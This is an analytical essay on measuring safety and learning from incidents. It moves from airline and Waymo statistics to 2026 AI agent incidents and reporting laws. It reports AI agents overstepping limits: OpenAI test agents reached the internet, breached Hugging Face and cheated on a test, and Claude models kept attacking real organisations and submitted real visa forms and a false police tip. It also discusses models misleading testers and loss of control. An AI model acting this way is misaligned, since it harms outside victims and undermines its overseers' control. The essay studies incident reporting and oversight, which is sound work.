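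Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997 and found that airlines improved more when their earlier troubles had varied causes. They suggested that varied causes make an airline search more deeply, while a run of similar events encourages a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly at airlines with a narrow range of operations. Bennett and Snyder list this study among those that used a similar model. It used an organisation's age in place of past successes, and they show that this substitution does not fix the problem. The finding about variety is less obviously a product of the flaw, but it also needs a new test.

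### Minor injuries and disasters

Since disasters are too rare to count, many companies track minor incidents instead. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, who wrote in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often drew this as a pyramid and concluded that reducing the number of accidents at the base would also reduce the number of major injuries at the top.

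This only works if minor and major events have the same causes. Suppose that on an oil rig, slips and cuts cause 95 per cent of minor injuries but only 10 per cent of deaths, and escaping oil and gas cause the rest. If the company prevented every slip and cut, minor injuries would fall by 95 per cent but deaths by only 10 per cent. Managers would probably think the rig had become much safer, although the main danger to the crew, escaping oil and gas, would be unchanged.

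Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, collect evidence against the pyramid. The Macondo oil well blew out in 2010 and killed 11 people after what they describe as six years without a recorded incident or injury. A study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 found a correlation of –0.82 between incident rates and deaths, so deaths were more common where fewer incidents were reported. They also cite a finding that passengers faced a higher risk of death on airlines that reported fewer incidents.

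These results are evidence against a fixed ratio, but they don't show that incidents make anyone safer. A badly run company may hide its minor injuries but can't easily hide a death. It would then report few incidents and many deaths, even if it actually had many incidents. A negative correlation could also appear over time if reporting improved while deaths fell.

Minor events are still worth counting if they could lead to disaster in a known way. A stuck relief valve is evidence about the risk of a meltdown, and a helicopter passing close to an airliner is evidence about the risk of a collision, but a sprained ankle in the car park isn't evidence about either. A company that wants an early measure of progress should therefore choose which events to count by what they could lead to, regardless of how common they are.

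### Safety that stops improving

Dekker and Pitzer also describe industries where minor injuries decline for years and then level off, but an occasional disaster still surprises everyone. They partly blame safety bureaucracy for this. People rewarded for low injury counts have a reason to hide injuries, managers with a spotless record start to feel invulnerable, and staff spend their time on paperwork. Two years before Macondo, BP had warned that it had too many risk processes and that they had become too complicated to manage.

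One ranking they cite, by Hallowell and Gambatese, placed incident investigations among the safety measures with the lowest returns, along with written policies and record-keeping. Support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and employee involvement had the highest returns. This is a problem for anyone who relies on incident learning. Investigations may do little because nobody acts on them, in which case the remedy is to act on them, but the ranking does not show whether this is the reason.

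Dekker and Pitzer's explanation is plausible, but their article is a review that looked for evidence of particular failings, so it can't show how much bureaucracy contributes to the levelling-off. Some of the levelling-off may instead reflect the difficulty of detecting improvement when accidents are few. If a site with three injuries a year halved its risk, it could take a decade or more of records to show the improvement. Risk also doesn't level off in every industry. Airlines have plenty of rules and paperwork, but their risk kept halving after most people would have expected it to stop.

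### Other reasons accidents become rarer

Airlines also benefited from changes that had little to do with studying their own accidents. Manufacturers built more reliable engines, partly to save fuel and maintenance. Airlines replaced old aircraft because they were expensive to run, and in doing so retired the less safe designs. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

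Competition can make an industry appear to have learned when it hasn't, and it can also hide learning that has happened. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, many new ones started flying jets. Barnett and Higgins found in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (1989) that between 1979 and 1986 the newcomers together had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established airlines, although most of them had no fatal accidents. The newcomers' record cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. An established airline could therefore have learned a lot even if the national average barely improved.

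One way to isolate the effect of a change is to compare the accidents it should prevent with those it should not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry introduces a collision warning device. Over the next ten years, collisions fall from 20 to 5 per 100 million flights and all other crashes fall from 80 to 40:

1. Other crashes halved, so general improvements would probably have halved collisions too, from 20 to 10.
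2. Collisions actually fell to 5.
3. The device can take credit for about 5 of the 15 collisions avoided per 100 million flights.

Better radar could also have prevented some of those five, so it helps if some airlines fitted the device years before others.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because regulators tend to act after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year usually follows a bad one whatever they do. A fair comparison uses several years before the change, including the good ones. The Shuttle is easier to interpret than most cases because NASA kept flying the same type of vehicle and the risk of flying it fell mainly in steps after accidents. However, those reductions are estimates from a model rather than counts of accidents.

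### Self-driving cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes the distance its cars travel without a human driver, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, report those results. The first three rows below come from Waymo:

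| Crashes per million miles | Period | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | To June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | To June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | To June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Serious crashes are few, but the difference between Waymo and human drivers is large enough to trust. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is a small count, the true average could be as high as 8.8, but that would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

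Waymo says it has not driven enough to report deaths separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's total distance. Even if Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, it would take far more driving to show the difference.

To show that it is learning, Waymo would need a lower crash rate than it had before, not just a lower one than human drivers have. Its current and earlier figures for the same four cities give about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to the end of 2025 and about 0.6 in the first half of 2026. If nothing had changed, luck would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The mix of cities also shifted between the two periods, so it is too early to say whether Waymo is learning.

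### Choosing the human drivers

Most of the dispute concerns the comparison group. Waymo uses crashes reported to the police in the areas where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upwards, because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent.

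The IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, so they didn't have to estimate the number of unreported crashes. They judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes would have been reported. This judgement is subjective, but the overall result is more convincing when different methods point in the same direction.

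Some results in the IIHS study are still unreliable because they are based on very few crashes. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, based on three.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human group includes old cars and distracted drivers, and say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. Newer equipment is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

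Whether the comparison should include distracted drivers depends on which trips a robotaxi replaces. If it replaces an average trip, the right comparison is the average driver, including the drunk and the sleepy, but if it replaces a trip by a sober professional, it prevents harm only if it is safer than that driver. In New York, a group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes causing serious injury or death than the city's taxis and other hired cars. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, says the claim is wrong. Waymo says that nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage data for professional drivers across its cities. Serious crashes are also so few that reclassifying one or two could change the answer considerably.

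Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which also makes the injury figures look better. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's advantage is about the same in airbag deployments as in injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the injury advantage.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that total figures like these can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. A system with a good average can still have a fault that appears only near a school bus or a fire engine, so investigators still need to study individual events.

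### AI without a denominator

Exposure data for self-driving cars are less complete than Santoro (2026) suggests in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, which calls these cars the one use of AI where exposure is largely known. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo provides its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS test, but the researchers could not say whether that was many or few without knowing Cruise's mileage.

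For most other uses of AI, nobody agrees what to count. If reports of harmful deepfakes double, people may be making twice as many, software may have become better at detecting them, or journalists may be paying more attention. A researcher could divide the reports by the number of fake videos made, the number of people who saw them or the number of chances to commit fraud, but no one records any of these. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but the number of hiring decisions that AI influences is unknown because employers don't have to disclose it and vendors don't report it.

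The amount of use can also be a poor measure of exposure when people change what they use a system for. If they ask a chatbot for recipes one year and let it manage their bank accounts the next, harm per conversation may rise even though the software has become more reliable at both tasks. Miles of city driving are a much more consistent measure of exposure than conversations with a chatbot.

Hospitals keep better records than most users of AI, but the choice of unit still makes a large difference. Suppose a hospital finds ten cases of harm in a year in which AI played some part:

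| What the hospital counts | Number in the year | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI system | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responded to AI advice | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Patient visits involving any AI | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The numbers are invented, but Santoro discusses all three units. Most outputs are produced in the background and no clinician sees them, so counting them makes the system look safest. Visits are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment. Decisions are probably the most useful unit, and hospitals could count them if their record systems marked each one, but most don't. Hospitals would still have to compare those patients with similar ones treated without AI to find out whether the AI caused the harm.

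## Reporting and learning from incidents with advanced AI

Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, who thinks the true number is probably over 80. About half of the disclosed cases affected an outside organisation. The developers don't routinely publish how many tests they run, so nobody can calculate a rate from the count.

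### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on keeping them off the internet. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

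OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's own announcement give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed that agents in training had reached the internet.
- **5 July:** Security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused in an internal system. They repaired the system and tests resumed.
- **11 July:** Agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.
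- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in. It did not know whose.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity on its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The agents reached dozens of servers and obtained passwords, keys and some private data. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that they also downloaded source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and data. The agents had also entered four accounts on other services, using login details they found publicly exposed.

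ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know about the breach until Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, but OpenAI's timeline dates its alert three days after the announcement. Hugging Face therefore noticed first on either account.

OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the breach in May, more than six weeks before it happened. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know that agents had been communicating with each other without permission, or what that implied. They fixed the system that had failed and restarted the tests. Something similar happened after Davis-Besse, when engineers saw the danger but the people running other reactors never heard about it. OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

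OpenAI investigated the agents' behaviour and training as well as the software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. These findings point to changes in how the company trains and tests models, whereas an investigator who looked only at the software flaws would have recommended only repairs.

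OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted access to it (OpenAI 2026). It also delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on software that monitors the agents' written reasoning. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's account of the breach, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

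### Visa forms and a false police tip

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In the worst case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

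Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, they did have access. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had noticed anything, so these incidents might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had said nothing. OpenAI's report led to the discovery of Anthropic's incidents within three days, whereas the lessons of the Davis-Besse incident had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

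Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. That description is only partly convincing. The mistake about internet access explains why Claude reached real systems, but in four of the six runs the model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Preventing a repeat would require better test arrangements and a model that stops when it notices such a mistake.

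Anthropic then widened its search to less serious events and published the results on 9 October. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When that version failed to load, Claude found the real form and submitted it. The State Department said it had received 20 visa applications this way. They were incomplete, and it processed none of them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, which is probably a mistake because that is nine months before the first application.

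In another test, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip from an invented witness. The site marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never saw it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

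The developers took very different amounts of time to notice these events:

| Event | Date | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Claude in three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
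| Visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". A strict deadline that starts on discovery would have shortened only those nine days.

Anthropic's first changes were also too narrow. It stopped its cybersecurity tests in July, and later cut off live internet access for those and some other high-risk tests. If the later date for the visa forms is right, Claude submitted 19 of them after the July report, in a test nobody had considered dangerous. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring reliably detects this kind of behaviour.

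### Control incidents and control near misses

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI), so the agencies refer to "SI control incidents".

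The National Law Review summarises a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits may be security measures or policies, written or implied, that define the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies treat that as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

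This definition applies whenever an agent crossed a limit, whether or not it hurt anyone. The unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in May would count as a control incident, though by the usual definition of harm it was at most a near miss. An agent that tried to get out and failed would probably be a control near miss. The agencies have therefore set the threshold at the failure of a safeguard, as nuclear regulators often do.

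Some cases are still hard to classify. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa forms fit well, because Claude's task was to use a practice form. The police tip fits less clearly, since nobody had told the model not to submit forms, and a company could argue that one piece of spam was not "significant". In Anthropic's July cases, the models had instructions to attack something, but not those organisations. A company that wanted to record few incidents could use any of these arguments.

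The agencies ask companies to do the following after an incident:

1. Stop the agents involved and pause similar ones.
2. Keep the model, the test environment and the logs for investigators.
3. Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised.
4. Make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, with an explanation of what the agents did and why.
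5. Before restarting, check that the improved safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend telling the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The fifth step covers much of what NASA and the FAA had to do before flying again, but a company can ignore all of the practices without breaking any law. The White House has told AI companies that disclosing incidents is "not optional", though PJ Media notes that it named no penalty for not doing so.

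TechRadar's contributor objects that the agencies wrote for developers and left out the organisations that developers' agents break into. None of the outside organisations on the contributor's list was training or testing an agent when another company's agent got in. Many organisations delete their logs after about 90 days, so a victim that learns of a breach late may have nothing left to investigate. OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

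### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that make developers report some incidents. California's law, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
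- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar triggers but a shorter deadline. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes DIGIT, the state office that will monitor incidents and enforce the act.

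The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. One applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The other, in Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid.

| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
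| Trigger | The four events above | Similar to California's | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, vital services or legal rights | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less for deaths and major disruption |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | EU AI Office | National authorities |
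| Near misses | Only the deception case | Only the deception case | No | No |
| Testing and internal use | Covered, if a trigger is met | Covered, if a trigger is met | Unclear for models never released | Mostly excluded before release |

The EU's two duties also start at different times. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Article 73 was due to take effect on the latter date, as Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) expected in January in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 depends on those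 rules to define which systems are high-risk, so in practice it can't apply until they do.

None of these laws clearly required a report on the Hugging Face breach:

- **California.** Officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The deception trigger comes closest, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But someone would have to show both that they had deceived the company and that catastrophe had become materially more likely.
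- **New York.** The law was not yet in force. With triggers so close to California's, it would probably have given the same answer.
- **The EU.** OpenAI did notify the authorities. Under a voluntary code that it has signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, that would be 25 July. Whether the act itself required a report is less clear, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

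The visa forms and the police tip would fall even further below these thresholds. So would the warning signs in May, when a report could have done the most good. American nuclear plants have to report an unplanned start of a safety system even if nothing is damaged. California could do something similar by keeping its legal duty to report and replacing three of its triggers with the federal definition of a control incident.

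### What GovAI would change

GovAI argues that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and voluntary disclosures, although several places already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses
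4. require more reliable ways of telling whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must keep
6. try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The first two would have made a difference before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had needed to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, someone would have had to write down what the agents had done and who was dealing with it. That document might well have reached the people who handled the July outage. The fourth responds to the five days when Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but didn't know whose it was. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

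The third is the largest change. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board that can demand a developer's records after an incident and publish what it finds. OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers, and GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations has left important questions unanswered. The reviewers may have been entirely honest, but NASA's Starliner team had a similar weakness, even though a federal agency had appointed it.

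#### Liability

Hoefer points out that candid reports can help plaintiffs and prosecutors in this industry too. After the Hugging Face breach, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI, which says the suit has no merit. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

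The FAA waives penalties for individual pilots who report honest mistakes, but not when there was an accident. This gives less support than it seems to for protecting AI developers that report incidents. A developer is more like an airline than a pilot, and some developers would be asking for protection after their agents had already harmed someone. It would be easier to defend a narrower bargain, in which regulators waive fines for harmless events that a company reports promptly, and the law protects the report but not the logs, which victims may need in court. Employees who report a problem need separate protection, including from their employer.

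#### Secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations, in some cases at their request. But a company that decides what to publish can also leave out whatever is embarrassing. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. He complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not answered or released its logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

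The leading developers already have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This can help them warn each other, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. In July, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called on OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the breach (Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report five weeks later.

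#### The burden of reporting

A law covering near misses could produce a very large number of reports. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If 1 in 10,000 of them showed an agent trying and failing to do something forbidden, that search alone would have found about 48,000 near misses. By comparison, NASA expects its aviation reporting system to receive about 126,000 reports a year from all of American aviation.

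Regulators could avoid most of this by asking for monthly totals of common, blocked attempts, and individual reports only when an agent did something new or got past at least one safeguard. They would also need to agree on terms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counted as an AI "incident". The federal definitions are now a starting point, but they cover only agents that exceed their instructions, and not, for example, a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice while working as its developer intended.

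#### Security

A detailed report can explain how to repeat an attack and may describe unfixed flaws. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop noted that prompts and outputs may contain private information, so keeping them for investigators also creates a risk. If a dangerous model is preserved, someone could steal it.

These are good reasons to control who sees a report and when, but not to avoid making one. A developer could tell the government and the victims immediately, give software makers time to fix the flaws in their products, and then publish an account that leaves out the methods. OpenAI did some of this when it told a product's maker about the flaws that OpenAI's agents had used.

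### How far the aviation model carries over

In some respects, AI developers have an easier job than aviation investigators. As with self-driving cars, one correction can reach every copy of a model. Airlines took years to install collision warnings one aircraft at a time, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it everywhere in a day. It can also stop a test model without losing much. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefly paused some training and tests.

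Developers also have unusually good records. An AI agent leaves a transcript of its actions and often of its reasoning, whereas a pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake. Anthropic could therefore find events that no one had reported, months after they happened. This should make under-reporting less of a problem than in aviation if developers search their transcripts, and it gives outsiders a reason to ask how thoroughly they have done so.

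A common fault can cause many failures at once. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks pooled their findings, which made them far more capable together than any one of them alone. An investigator who assumed that each agent would fail independently would have badly underestimated the danger. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of downloadable models can't easily observe incidents either, and want reporting to include the companies that build and run agents with these models.

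Fernández Ashman and colleagues also warn that agents from different companies may cause harm together without any one agent clearly failing. They criticize the EU's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that a single system is at fault. When two airliners nearly collide, investigators can get recordings from both, but if two companies' agents interact badly, each company may hold only part of the evidence and have no duty to share it.

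#### Repeating the failure

An AI model may respond differently each time it gets the same task. NIST's workshop identified this as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000. If investigators repeat the task 1,000 times, they have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. They need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. After a correction, they need just as many runs without the dangerous behaviour to show that its rate has fallen below 1 in 1,000.

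This is much more practical than flying a new spacecraft 807 times, so the variation alone doesn't have to make an investigation fail. Recreating the conditions is harder. The Hugging Face breach depended on live websites, flaws that engineers have since fixed, and messages from many other agents. Investigators can replay parts of it, but not all of it.

Unlike the Comet's fuselage in its test tank, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and they say that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but investigators shouldn't rely on it as they would on data from a flight recorder.

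#### Corrections that do not last

An airliner design may stay in service for decades, long enough for engineers to find its faults and for airlines to benefit from the repairs. AI developers replace their models within months. When OpenAI published its findings in August, it had already shut down the model mainly responsible and was preparing a more capable one.

Anthropic's July cases involved three models. The oldest kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The second noticed signs that it was on the real internet but explained them away. The newest stopped, but only after breaking in. This could mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases, and nobody can assume that the next model will stop too.

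Retraining a model may also correct less than its developer hopes. OpenAI thinks its agents' unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents were allowed to work together. If permitted teamwork in one setting can lead to forbidden teamwork in another, the effects of training are hard to predict, and a model taught to obey limits in one setting might not obey them elsewhere. For example, a model trained not to break into websites during hacking tests may still submit a real form when a practice form doesn't load. Retraining could even hide the problem, which is why the federal agencies advise developers to avoid corrections that make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

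Aviation's methods therefore seem better suited to fixing problems in AI companies than in AI models. Many of the failures in 2026 were familiar: a warning that didn't reach the right people, a misunderstanding with a contractor, and a first repair that covered too few cases. Better reporting, independent investigation and stricter isolation can address all of these, and they remain useful when the company replaces its model. A change to the model itself is much less certain to last. Developers should test the change on tasks unlike the one that went wrong, repeat those tests on every new model, and keep the outer safeguards even when the results are good.

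## How much loss to accept from advanced AI

In every case so far, people remained who could correct the failure. NASA lost two Shuttle crews and changed the vehicle each time, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could investigate the breach of July 2026. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a loss that nobody would be able to correct. If they are right, the people who set an acceptable loss level for such a system can't count on being able to revise it after a failure.

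### Losses that people can learn from

A loss is recoverable here if enough people and institutions survive it to find the cause and prevent a repeat. The victims may not recover. Elaine Herzberg died in Tempe, but investigators could still examine the self-driving test car that hit her. Human extinction would be unrecoverable, and so would a permanent loss of control, in which people survived but could no longer shut down or change the AI systems.

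Even a relatively small event can be partly irreversible, for example if someone steals a model:

| Loss | Who could learn from it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi kills a pedestrian | Everyone | Set a limit on the crash rate, count crashes and correct faults |
| Agents break into thousands of companies | Everyone, after expensive repairs | Restrict what agents can reach, and stop at the first sign of trouble |
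| Criminals copy a dangerous model | Everyone, but nobody can recall the copies | Prevent the theft, because the lesson protects only later models |
| People can no longer shut AI systems down | Nobody with the power to use the lesson | Show beforehand that this is extremely unlikely |

People could also gradually lose the ability to learn from failures. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes failures that make later failures harder to notice. For example, doctors who rely on an AI system for years may stop checking its advice and lose the skill to tell when it is wrong. Each satisfactory use adds to their trust, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it can't show how common this is.

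### Rare failures at a very large scale

If an AI system fails once in a billion uses and people use it ten billion times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is also one in a billion, but that is per flight hour, and all the airliners of one type might fly a total of 100 million hours over their service lives. The AI system would reach 100 million uses in less than 15 minutes.

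Ten failures a day would be an excellent record if each one were a spoiled recipe, and investigators would have plenty of cases to study. But suppose that one failure in a million were a disaster from which nobody could recover:

1. Ten failures a day is 3,650 a year.
2. 3,650 / 1,000,000 is 0.00365, or about 1 in 270 a year.

NASA's contracts allow roughly that risk for a few volunteers on one flight to the space station, but with advanced AI everyone on Earth would face it every year.

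The failures may not be spread evenly, either. Copies of a model share the same faults, so a year could pass without any failures before an unusual condition causes 3,650 in one afternoon. Hospitals and banks that could cope with ten failures a day might not cope with that. A limit on the risk per use therefore helps little unless someone also limits the total risk per year and the number of copies that can fail together.

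### The argument against trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity cannot deal with threats to its survival by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. It would have to foresee them and pay for precautions in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applied this argument to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that researchers in most fields can fail, learn and try again, but that developers must succeed on their first real attempt with a system capable of killing everyone.

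The argument has three premises:

1. Some AI failures could be irreversible.
2. The first irreversible failure may come without adequate warning.
3. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.

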